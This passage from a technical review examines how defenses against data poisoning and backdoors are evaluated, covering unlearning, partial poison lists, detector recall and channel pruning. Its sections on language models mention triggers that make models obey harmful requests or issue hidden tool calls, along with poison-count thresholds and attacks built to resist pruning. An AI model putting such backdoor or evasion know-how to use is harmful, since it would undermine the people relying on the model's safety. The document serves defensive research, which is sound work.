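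These results don't rule out a way to remove known poison without retraining. Both models were small, and the compute limit was tight for some methods. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, SCRUB used 27% as much computation as retraining, well above the 10% limit. Pawelczyk and colleagues searched over learning rates but list only one group of settings for SCRUB. For NegGrad+, they weighted the loss on the poison at 0.001 and the loss on the retain set at 0.999. Their results may therefore understate how well SCRUB and NegGrad+ can work with a complete list of the poison.

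### Backdoors that unlearning can remove

Simple image backdoors appear to be much easier to unlearn. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, put a small patch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and changed their labels to class 0. When all the poison was known, most methods brought the ASR close to that of a retrained ResNet-18 and kept accuracy high. The retrained model's ASR was about 10% only because the test set included images that already belonged to class 0.

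Five methods failed. FCS left an attack success rate of 35%, and L-CODEC made the network assign every input to class 0. FCS had been among the most effective methods against label flipping, where the attacker swaps labels between pairs of classes and adds no trigger. Success against one kind of poison is therefore weak evidence of success against another, even with the same network and dataset.

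The results for SSD are similar. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved SSD's removal of poison triggers and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD failed against Gaussian poison at every setting Pawelczyk and colleagues tried. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, suggest a more specific reason. A trigger that looks the same in every poisoned image probably depends on a small set of weights, which a method like SSD can shrink. Corruption with no shared pattern is more likely to be spread across the network, so removing it does more damage. Gaussian poison, with different noise in every image, is an extreme case of this.

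Larger models may also be easier to repair. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, worked with CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. Their defender knows the true trigger and adds it to 1,500 new examples with the attacker's target caption, so this is a trigger oracle and not a list of the original poison. The defender first trains the backdoored model further on these examples, which strengthens the backdoor, and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights:

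$$\hat\tau = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_b - \alpha\, \hat\tau.$$

Here $\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights, $\theta_{b+t}$ are the weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. On the larger of two CLIP models, the correction reduced the ASR of four attacks from at least 99.8% to below 0.2%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points at most.

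Plain gradient ascent on the same examples did just as well, with an ASR of 0.02% or less. Against BadCLIP, the attack hardest to remove with clean data, three defenses that fine-tuned the model on 100,000 clean examples left an ASR between 73.6% and 99.3%. This supports the idea that some poison moves the weights in directions that fine-tuning on clean data cannot correct.

Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that large pre-trained models keep the backdoor separate from ordinary knowledge in their weights. But they did not test the attacks Pawelczyk and colleagues used, so the difference could come from the attack as much as from the model. Raising the loss on a triggered image with the wrong caption also conflicts less with ordinary knowledge than raising it on a correctly labelled truck. Gradient ascent could match the subtraction method after one or two epochs, but even here, training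 for longer often caused a sharp drop in clean accuracy.

### Limits of using only the poison

Methods such as gradient ascent are attractive for large models because they need only the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove that such methods cannot always reproduce the retrained model. They consider two linear models that trained on the same datasets in a different order, so their weights differ by some $\Delta_0$. Both then use gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ to unlearn the same $k$ samples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$. After $t$ steps the difference is

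$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)^{t} \Delta_0.$$

The part of $\Delta_0$ that affects predictions on the forgotten samples grows exponentially with $t$, so after enough steps the two models are too far apart for both to be close to the same retrained model. A defender could stop earlier, but would need to know when to stop, and the right time can depend on the order of training.

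Yu and colleagues saw the same dependence on training order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence, one of which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and then tried to make it unlearn the refusals. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 7.89 when they were learned first, but by only 0.18 when they were learned last. If poison behaves similarly, poison introduced in the final stage of fine-tuning could be especially slow to unlearn.

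*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) also proves that unlearning from the forget set alone is not always possible. But *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that doing so can succeed with a single gradient ascent step in linear models and small networks, under certain assumptions.

These limits apply to matching the retrained model, a stricter goal than removing a backdoor. A defender may accept a model that differs from the retrained one as long as the trigger no longer works.

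### Relearning a removed backdoor

A small amount of training can sometimes restore a trigger that no longer works. *Forgetting by Rewriting* tests this by training a repaired model on batches of 120 clean images and eight poisoned ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which unlearns the samples it flags, had reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of one backdoored ResNet-18 to 3.3%, but 100 steps of this training raised it to 97.0%. Five clean models averaged 28.5% after the same number of steps.

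The 97.0% shows that a model can have an ASR close to a clean model's and still relearn the backdoor much faster. The figure comes from a single model, and the defense had unlearned only 450 poisoned samples, so it does not show what a complete list would achieve. An evaluator who has the poison can run the same relearning test on any unlearned model, with a retrained model as the control.

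## What happens when only part of the poison is known

A defender rarely has a complete list of the poisoned samples and usually knows of only a few. An evaluator can simulate this by giving the defender only part of the true list. Repeating the test with different fractions of the list produces a curve of the defense's score against the fraction known, rather than a single oracle score.

### How to draw the curve

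Let $F$ be the part of the poisoned set $P$ that the evaluator reveals. The revealed fraction is

$$\alpha = \frac{|F|}{|P|}.$$

The evaluator starts at $\alpha = 0.1$, picks $F$ at random, and lets the defender respond as if everything outside $F$ were clean. The evaluator measures ASR and clean accuracy, repeats the test with other random choices of $F$, then moves on to $\alpha = 0.2$ and so on up to 1, where the defender has the full list. When $\alpha < 1$, any response that trains on the samples outside $F$ also trains on $(1-\alpha)|P|$ poisoned samples.

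Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) set the problem in this form in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They compare responses by how large $\alpha$ must be for the result to come close to that of retraining with the full list, say within 90%.

The experiments used two kinds of corrupted training data. The BadNets attack turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white in the bottom right corner and changed the image's label to class 0. Class confusion, which has no trigger, swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Most of the main experiments corrupted 1% of the training set, but confusing cats with dogs on CIFAR-10 corrupted 10%. The score was accuracy on the affected test images (those with the trigger, or those from the two confused classes), so higher is better, unlike with the ASR.

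On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, deleting the known poisoned images and retraining brought no improvement when the defender knew less than 80% of all the BadNets images. When the defender knew all of them, deleting and retraining gave the best result of any method. Under class confusion, accuracy rose steadily as the defender knew of more mislabelled images.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most for the known poison, removed the BadNets effect when the defender knew only 10% of the poison, or 50 images on CIFAR-10. It took about two minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. SSD also did not help with class confusion.

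Goel and colleagues divided each weight's importance for the known corrupted images by its importance for the remaining data. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 with BadNets, but none reached 200 with class confusion, so in that case there was no small group of weights to shrink.

SSD is also sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues chose them using validation accuracy and the share of known poisoned images whose classification changed. A real defender could calculate both without knowing about the undiscovered poison. However, few of the settings that preserved accuracy well also removed the backdoor.

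The BadNets results were similar on PCam, a set of lymph-node scans that a model labels as cancerous or not, except for SCRUB's. SCRUB, which trains the model to change its answers on the known poison, had done poorly on the other datasets but worked well here because, with only two classes, changing a wrong answer makes it right.

### Why finding most of the poison may change nothing

In the running example, a detector that finds 400 of the 500 poisoned images leaves 100 in a training set of 49,600. That is 0.2% of the data, but it can be enough to plant the backdoor again when the company retrains. The BadNets experiment on CIFAR-10 used the same numbers, and retraining without 400 of the 500 images did not remove the effect. Goel and colleagues also ran a version that started with 100 poisoned images, and the attack still worked.

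Suppose that an attack needs about $m$ poisoned samples to succeed. Deletion then helps only if fewer than $m$ remain, which requires

$$\alpha > 1 - \frac{m}{|P|}.$$

The required fraction therefore rises with the amount of poison. If 100 images are enough for the attack, the defender has to find more than the following:

| Poisoned images at the start | Share the defender must find |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
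| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 98% |

This is a simplification, because $m$ differs between attacks and models, and can vary between training runs. But experiments on language models suggest that the number of remaining poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, changing the amount of clean data had little effect on the ASR.

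The pretraining attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. If a defender found and removed 80% of 500 poisoned documents, the 100 left would probably be too few for the attack to work. If there were 5,000, removing 80% would leave 1,000, four times the number that worked.

*SilentCall* (2026) found a higher threshold for a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden tool calls (commands to other software). Across 161 training runs of a four-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never reached an ASR of 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples affected whether the model learned the backdoor, but not how strong the backdoor was once learned, so ASR rises almost in a single step as poisoned examples are added.

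On speech commands, the threshold was much lower. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings and relabelled them "left". They then used the true list of poisoned recordings to build filters that missed one, two, four, eight or more of them. A few dozen missed recordings were enough for the attack success rate (ASR) to rise sharply, so a filter would have to find more than 99% of the poison to prevent this. Spectral Signatures found 70%, which lowered the ASR only from 99.75% with no defense to 99.51%.

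Schoepf and colleagues attribute the steep curve to the regularity of the corruption, meaning how much the corrupted samples have in common. A network can learn the link between a trigger and a class from a few examples and then apply it to every triggered input. But a randomly mislabelled image teaches the network only a wrong answer for that image, so the defender repairs a little of the damage with each one found.

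### Recall and attack success

If a defender deletes whatever a detector flags, $\alpha$ equals the detector's recall (its true positive rate). If the curve is flat up to 80% or 99% and then drops, raising recall from 30% to 70% may not lower the ASR at all, while raising it from 98% to 99.5% may remove the backdoor.

Where the drop comes also depends on the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger tested D-ST, a rival to their own defense. D-ST splits the training set and trains only on the part it classifies as clean. The table gives its results for five attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 5,000 poisoned images and the same type of network. The numbers of remaining images are calculated from the recall.

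| Attack | Recall | Poisoned images left | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.98% | 1 | 0.01% |
| Trojan | 99.54% | 23 | 0.22% |
| Blend | 98.59% | about 70 | 55.48% |
| IAB | 89.24% | 538 | 22.00% |
| WaNet | 23.62% | 3,819 | 99.72% |

IAB's trigger varies from image to image, while Blend mixes the same faint picture into every image it poisons. D-ST missed nearly eight times as many poisoned images from IAB, yet the Blend attack succeeded more than twice as often. Poison made up 0.44% of the remaining data for Blend and 1.34% for IAB, so the difference in dataset size does not explain this. The network probably needs fewer examples to learn a constant pattern than a varying one.

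Zhao and Wressnegger's own defense, HARVEY, had almost the same recall on WaNet (98.54%) as D-ST had on Blend, but it left an ASR of 1.22%. From recall alone, one would have expected the two defenses to work about equally well.

Even for one attack, recall does not determine the attack success rate. Thebaud and colleagues' own filter found 99.72% of the poisoned recordings, missing about 15. The attack success rate was 0.25% when the filter also deleted suspicious recordings from other classes, and 5.15% when it deleted only from the target class. Chance could explain that gap, but it is less likely to explain the gap for another target word, where the rates were 7.6% and 36.0%.

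An evaluation of a detector should therefore report how many poisoned samples remain, and the ASR after retraining without the flagged ones.

### Getting more out of a partial list

Retraining does badly with a partial list because it deletes the known samples without using what they have in common. In the running example, a defender who looks at the 50 known images will see the same square in all of them and can then search the other 49,950 images for it, so a tenth of the list can be nearly as informative as all of it. The identification gap at $\alpha = 0.1$ is therefore almost the whole backdoor if the defender retrains, and much smaller if the defender uses SSD.

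Finding the remaining poison will not always be so easy. Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory that suggest it may be impossible when the known set is small, the manipulation is hard to see and the data have many dimensions (a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072).

Some methods do not need any of the original poison. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume that the defender knows the type of corruption and can create new examples of it, for instance by adding the trigger to other images. They use the same weight subtraction as Abdelraheem and colleagues, choosing the smallest correction that brings the ASR on the new examples down to 1%. This nearly eliminated BadNets-style backdoors. They argue that new examples can replace the old ones because a backdoored model responds to the trigger on any image. Random label noise has no shared pattern, so unlearning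 methods that target individual memorised mistakes tend to fail on new examples.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* describes RELOAD, which resets the weights most closely tied to the known poison and then trains the model on the rest of the data. RELOAD worked on CIFAR-10 when only ten of 100 poisoned images had been identified. On CIFAR-100, a method called BadT did better than RELOAD but needed much more computation. BadT had done poorly in Goel and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the setup.

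Schoepf and colleagues designed their method, REM, for cases where the defender doesn't know how regular the corruption is or how much of it is missing from the list. REM adds spare channels to the network and removes the known corruption from the original ones. It then trains on the whole dataset, sending all the known corrupted images through the same spare channels so that these learn the corruption instead of the original channels. Finally, it deletes the spare channels.

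REM was tested on 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with ten values of $\alpha$ and three kinds of corruption (random labels, class confusion and a trigger). The score was accuracy on clean test images multiplied by accuracy on the corrupted images, measured against their correct labels. REM averaged 73.4%, retraining 48.5% and no unlearning 31.7%. Potion, a successor to SSD, handles triggers well but averaged only 36.2% because it badly damages the model when the corruption has no pattern.

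The comparison also included an oracle version of REM, which knows every corrupted image when it assigns images to the spare channels. Averaged over three kinds of corruption, ordinary REM performed almost as well. A better detector would therefore improve REM little on average, though the gap could be larger for one kind of corruption.

### Why random revealing flatters the defense

All these curves depend on how the evaluator chooses the known samples. Goel and colleagues draw them uniformly at random from the poison, so even a short list is representative. They justify this with the example of a developer who carefully inspects a random part of the dataset. If the developer makes no mistakes, $\alpha$ equals the share of the data inspected. In the running example, finding 50 of the 500 poisoned images would require checking about 5,000 images, and finding 400 would require checking about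 40,000.

Most defenders would use an automatic detector instead, and a detector finds the poison that is easiest for it to recognise. Suppose 250 of the 500 images carry a square and the other 250 carry faint stripes. A random tenth of the poison would contain about 25 of each. A detector that recognises only squares could reach $\alpha = 0.5$ without finding any striped images, and a method like SSD would then have no examples from which to identify and shrink the weights that respond to stripes. The curve from random revealing would therefore overstate how well the defense works with this detector, even though the detector found five times as much poison as the random sample.

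Real lists also contain clean samples, which the standard curve leaves out. When HARVEY searched for BadNets poison, 44% of the images it flagged were clean. Goel and colleagues mention false positives as a complication for future work. These false positives could especially harm methods that change the weights most important for the listed samples.

A more realistic test would reveal samples in the order a real detector ranks them, including its mistakes, and plot the result beside the random curve. The difference between the curves would show how much the defense depends on having a representative list.

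The ASR also may not fall as the defender deletes more samples. Di and colleagues showed in 2023 that deleting some of the samples an attacker planted can itself activate an attack.

### How close detectors come to the full list

On standard image attacks, the best recent detectors find almost all the poison. The next table compares HARVEY with the detector in *SCR*. The SCR detector uses trusted images to estimate what each sample's internal features would look like without poison, then searches for a deviation that many samples share. Both sets of results use CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18.

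| | HARVEY | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 6 | 12 |
| Poison rate | 5% to 10% | 1% to 5% |
| Trusted clean images | None | 30 per class |
| Average recall | 99.71% | 99.71% |
| Lowest recall | 98.54% (WaNet) | 98.20% (BadNets) |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | About 3% to 9% | 0.6% to 5.9% |

The attacks and poison rates differ, so the identical averages do not mean that the detectors are equally good. SCR was tested on rarer poison and flagged fewer clean images, but it had trusted data and relies on the attack having a single target class. In the same comparison, SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisoned samples, and it averaged 85.95%.

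After deletion and retraining, the average ASR was 0.54% with SCR and 1.11% with an oracle that deleted exactly the poisoned images. The ASR was probably lower with SCR because SCR also deleted clean images from the target class, which makes a model less likely to predict that class. Accuracy on the target class was also lower with SCR, at 92.95% compared with 95.26% for the oracle.

Whether such detectors could find all the poison in an unfamiliar attack is another matter. Khaddaj and colleagues, who hold that only assumptions can separate a trigger from natural features, find four kinds in earlier defenses, each of which can fail:

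- Poisoned and clean samples separate in the network's internal features. An attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as being small. The hats they pasted onto pictures of cats do not fit.
- Poison does not improve the model's accuracy on clean data. Clean-label poison sometimes does.
- The features a model needs occur in more samples than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are rare.

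Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on samples with the feature when $k$ other training samples have it too. The output here is a measure of how strongly the model favours the sample's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more sample:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

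If $\phi$ is the trigger, $k$ is the number of poisoned samples left after a partial deletion, so $g_\phi$ describes the retraining curve by how many poisoned samples remain rather than how many were deleted. To estimate it for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and grouped them by how many poisoned images each half contained. They defend the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature by arguing that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would then have no reason to flag the weaker one.

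The argument that detection needs assumptions rests on examples rather than a formal proof, and some assumptions may still hold for most real attacks. The results for HARVEY and SCR suggest that the assumptions behind those two methods hold for many standard attacks. But the *SCR* experiments also include BAAT, which uses natural-looking attributes as triggers, much like the hats. At a 1% poison rate on CIFAR-10, four of the nine detectors found less than 1% of BAAT's poison. Confusion Training found all of it there but none on Tiny-ImageNet. SCR found all of it on both datasets, but it used trusted images to show what untouched data look like, which is itself an assumption about the data.

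An evaluator can confirm that a detector has reached $\alpha = 1$ because the evaluator planted the poison. A defender does not know $|P|$, so the defender cannot tell from the length of a list of suspects whether it is complete. The defender could inspect a random sample of the remaining data. If a share $q$ of it is poisoned, the chance of seeing no poison among $n$ inspected samples is about $e^{-qn}$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/q$. In the running example, ruling out 100 remaining images with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 inspections, and ruling out ten would take about 15,000. This works only if the defender can recognise the poison. With correctly labelled cats in hats, the defender would need to know which hats the attacker had added.

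## Pruning the channels that carry the backdoor

A defender who has only a finished model can still search it for the channels that respond to the trigger and prune them. To give this defender perfect knowledge, a channel oracle ranks the channels by how strongly they respond to the true trigger.

An evaluator who poisoned the training data knows which samples are poisoned but not which channels carry the backdoor, because training determines the channels. The evaluator therefore has to compute the channel ranking from the trained model and the trigger. An attacker who edits the weights by hand may be able to choose the channels directly.

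Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced a measure for this, Trigger-Activated Change (TAC). Let $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ be the map that channel $k$ of layer $l$ produces for input $x$, and $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger. Over a set $D$ of test inputs,

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(T(x)) \right\rVert_2 .$$

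The norm combines the changes at every position of the map into one nonnegative number. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, some layers had a few channels with far higher TAC values than the rest. Zheng and colleagues proposed TAC for studying backdoors rather than as a defense, because defenders generally don't have the trigger.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) calls TAC an "oracle metric" but defines it as the average signed change rather than the average absolute change. If the trigger raises a channel by 1 on one image and lowers it by 1 on another, the absolute version gives 1 and the signed version gives 0. A channel that the trigger switches off ranks high in the absolute version and at the bottom in the signed version, so an evaluation should state which version it uses.

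### Running the test

The evaluator runs the same clean inputs through the model with and without the trigger, computes TAC for each channel, and ranks the channels. Ranking within each layer is safer because maps in different layers differ in size. The evaluator then sets the top channel's output to zero, measures ASR and clean accuracy on other inputs, prunes the next channel, and so on. The result is the lowest ASR among the steps that still meet the accuracy requirement.

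This invented example has four channels, each producing a single number, and two images. The arrows show how each activation changes when the evaluator adds the trigger.

| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | TAC | Average without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 → 6.1 | 0.3 → 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| C | 2.0 → 3.0 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

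Channel A is active almost only when the trigger is present. B responds to the trigger but also to ordinary images. Pruning from the top might give these results:

| Pruned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 94% |
| A | 40% | 94% |
| A and B | 3% | 81% |
| A, B and C | 2% | 52% |

If the model has to keep 90% accuracy, the defender must stop after pruning A, which leaves an ASR of 40%. Against a clean-model baseline of 2%, that is a response gap of 38 points. The defender knows that B carries the rest of the backdoor but can't remove it without losing too much accuracy.

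### Substitutes for the true ranking

A real defender has never seen the trigger and has to estimate which channels respond to it. The oldest proxy is low activation on clean inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a backdoor uses spare capacity in the network, so its neurons should be dormant on those inputs. They averaged each channel's activation over clean inputs, pruned the least active channels of the last convolutional layer first, and then fine-tuned the network on clean data.

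In the example, ranking the channels by dormancy gives the order D, A, C, B. Pruning D does not lower the ASR, but pruning A next brings it to the same 40% that the oracle reached. The identification gap is zero, even though the two rankings are quite different.

Zheng and colleagues use a substitute that needs no data at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If channel $k$ has the constant $L_k$, then

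$$\text{TAC}_k \;\le\; L_k \cdot \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \lVert x - T(x) \rVert_2 .$$

A channel that reacts strongly to a small trigger must therefore have a large constant. But a channel with a large constant may be highly sensitive to something other than the trigger.

The exact constant is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound: the product of the largest factors by which the channel's own weights and each earlier layer can stretch their inputs. The earlier layers contribute the same amount to every channel in a layer, so only the channel's own factor $\sigma_k$ matters for the comparison. Their method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), removes a channel if

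$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the factors in that layer and $u$ is a setting, 3 by default on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues support the substitution with a scatter plot for one attack, BadNets, in which most channels with extremely high TAC also have abnormally high bounds. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP lowered the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and accuracy by 0.67 points, in under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

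Iwahana and colleagues try to reconstruct the trigger-activated changes themselves, in the last layer before the classifier. Write $h(x)$ for the activations there and $w_j$ for the weights the classifier uses for class $j$. For each class $k$, they find the shortest shift $s$ that would move every clean reference image into that class:

$$\min_s \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot\left(h(x_i) + s\right) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k.$$

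A backdoor makes the target class easy to reach from everywhere, so the target class's shift should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the class average under six attacks, while no class in a clean model was more than 1.48 standard deviations below average. The target class's shift then serves as the estimate of TAC.

Each substitute was scored by how many of the top-ranked channels under true TAC it also ranked at the top. The reconstruction overlapped heavily with true TAC near the top of the ranking on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and a traffic-sign dataset. The best of the older methods was Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), which makes the model unlearn clean data and then recover, to expose channels that ordinary images don't need. Its overlap was high on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs but low on Tiny-ImageNet.

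The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over six attacks on a ResNet-18.

| Ranking | Response | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | None | 99.71% | 93.73% |
| Dormancy | Prune, then fine-tune | 19.57% | 93.48% |
| Lipschitz bound | Prune | 29.33% | 75.73% |
| RNP | Prune | 62.65% | 93.56% |
| Reconstructed change | Prune | 46.02% | 90.69% |
| Reconstructed change | Prune, then fine-tune | 47.87% | 93.52% |
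| Reconstructed change | Fine-tune against the shift | 2.43% | 92.24% |

A closer match to the true ranking did not reliably mean a lower ASR. Dormancy is a cruder estimate of that ranking than the reconstruction, yet with the same pruning ratio and fine-tuning it left less than half the ASR, even though its average includes an ASR of 100% for BadNets. On Tiny-ImageNet the order reversed, with 33.35% for dormancy and 0.17% for the reconstruction. RNP left an ASR of 62.65% on CIFAR-10, where it matched the true ranking well, and only 11.24% on Tiny-ImageNet, where it matched the ranking poorly and lost more than eight points of accuracy.

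The comparison does not include pruning by true TAC, which would have separated the identification gap from the response gap. Because the reconstructed ranking was close to the true one, pruning by the true ranking at the same ratio would probably not have lowered ASR much below 46%. If so, most of the remaining ASR comes from the response gap.

CLP did much worse in Iwahana and colleagues' evaluation than in its original one, even with the same threshold, dataset and type of network. For WaNet, Zheng and colleagues report an ASR of 0.56% and an accuracy of 94.06% after pruning. Iwahana and colleagues got an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 10.23%, so the pruned network apparently assigned almost every image to the target class. They trained their own backdoored models, and differences in training may have changed which channels exceeded the threshold.

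### The stopping problem

A defender with a good ranking still has to decide how many channels to prune, with only clean accuracy as a guide.

Liu and colleagues saw pruning go through roughly three phases. It first removed channels that were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, which had no effect on accuracy or the ASR. It then removed channels that only the trigger activated, and the ASR fell sharply while accuracy held. Finally, it reached channels needed for clean inputs, and accuracy fell. Because accuracy is flat in the first two phases, a defender can't use it to tell whether the backdoor is still there.

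In their three attacks, on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, the attack success rate dropped only after they had pruned 68% to 82% of the channels in the layer. They write that the defender "cannot determine the threshold since she does not know the backdoor."

The solution was to keep pruning until accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. This reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The figure for signs is not quite comparable, because any wrong answer counts as a success in that attack. The rule also reduces accuracy when there is no backdoor, since pruning stops only once accuracy has dropped.

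Researchers still use versions of this rule. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) runs fine-pruning as a baseline by trying ratios from 10% to 95% and keeping the largest one that lowers performance on clean data by no more than 2.5%. Iwahana and colleagues instead pruned a fixed 20% in every test. When they ranked channels by dormancy and then fine-tuned, this brought the ASR below 14% for five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10. But 20% may have been too little for BadNets, and a higher ratio might also have lowered the 46% that remained after pruning by the reconstructed changes, so these results don't necessarily mean the rankings were poor.

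CLP has a similar problem, because someone has to choose $u$. Zheng and colleagues found that a value of about 9 was best for VGG-16, another image network. That value did not work on other architectures, though values between 3 and 4 were acceptable on all of them. A defender with no data can't even check clean accuracy. Choosing a very low $u$ to be safe doesn't work either, because the ASR for some attacks rose to 100% when nearly all the channels were pruned.

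An evaluator can measure the effect of this uncertainty by pruning twice by the true ranking. One run stops at the point with the lowest ASR that meets the accuracy requirement, and the other stops by a rule that uses only clean accuracy. Both runs prune channels in the same order, so any difference between them comes from knowing when to stop.

### Where the channel oracle stops being a bound

The lowest ASR in the test is a floor only for defenses that prune whole channels in order of TAC. A defender with the same knowledge might do better by pruning in another order, weakening channels instead of deleting them, or retraining them.

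One reason is that a channel can serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, like B in the example. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) looked for this overlap by removing one filter at a time from backdoored ResNet-18 models and measuring the change in loss on clean inputs and on triggered inputs with the attacker's label. Some filters mattered for only one task and others for neither, but removing "hybrid" filters raised both losses.

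The defender needs the trigger to make these measurements, so they are a different channel oracle, based on the effect of removing a channel instead of how strongly it responds. The defender can also use them to prune in a better order, starting with filters that the backdoor depends on but the ordinary task does not.

An attacker who controls training can deliberately make clean and backdoor behaviour overlap. Liu and colleagues built an attack that confines both to the same small set of neurons. On faces, accuracy was already below 23% by the time pruning reduced the ASR. On speech, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. An attacker can also spread a backdoor across the network, as Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) do in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Pruning by the true ranking then lowers clean accuracy as well.

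TAC also ignores what the rest of the network does with a channel. In the last layer before the classifier, this is easy to write down. If the trigger changes the activation of channel $k$ by $\Delta_k$, the target class $t$ gains on the true class $y$ by

$$\sum_k \left(w_{t,k} - w_{y,k}\right) \Delta_k .$$

Suppose one channel changes by 5.5 and has a weight difference of 0.1, while another changes by 3 and has a weight difference of 1. The first adds 0.55 to the target's lead and the second adds 3, but TAC ranks the first higher. A channel with a negative weight difference works against the backdoor, so pruning it would strengthen the attack.

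Removing one channel at a time takes these weights into account but can miss channels that back each other up. If either of two channels is enough to trigger the target answer, removing one alone changes little, so both look unimportant. To find the best set of channels to remove, the evaluator would have to test combinations. A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and far more sets of three or more, so in practice an evaluator can try only a few search strategies.

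Fine-tuning can repair channels that pruning would have to remove. In Liu and colleagues' attack on face recognition, the backdoor uses neurons that clean images also activate, so training on clean data can change them. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR of this attack from 99.8% to 0%. It left the ASR at 43.5% for the ordinary speech attack, where clean inputs don't activate the backdoor neurons, so fine-tuning doesn't change them. Pruning before fine-tuning left the ASR of the speech attack at 2%.

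Fine-tuning after pruning can restore the backdoor. In Iwahana and colleagues' experiments with BadNets on CIFAR-10, pruning channels by the reconstructed changes in their activations lowered the ASR to 37.74%, but fine-tuning on clean data then raised it back to 100%. Their own method keeps all the channels and fine-tunes the network to give the correct answer even when those changes are added to the activations. It lowered the ASR for BadNets to 10.88%.

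### Pruning language models

Language models have no convolutional channels, so researchers prune neurons or attention heads instead. Attention heads are the parts that let the model use information from other words in the text.

How well pruning works depends on the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests five pruning methods that do not use the trigger. For a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests, pruning half of the attention heads lowered the ASR from about 21% to 10%, and pruning half of the feed-forward layers lowered it to 7%. The model kept about three quarters of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing half of the individual weights across the model lowered the ASR to about 2%, but the MMLU score fell to about 0.30, where guessing gives 0.25. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of the model's answers persisted, and sometimes grew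 stronger, as pruning damaged the rest of the model. *ToxScreen* concludes that this backdoor is at least as widely distributed as general ability.

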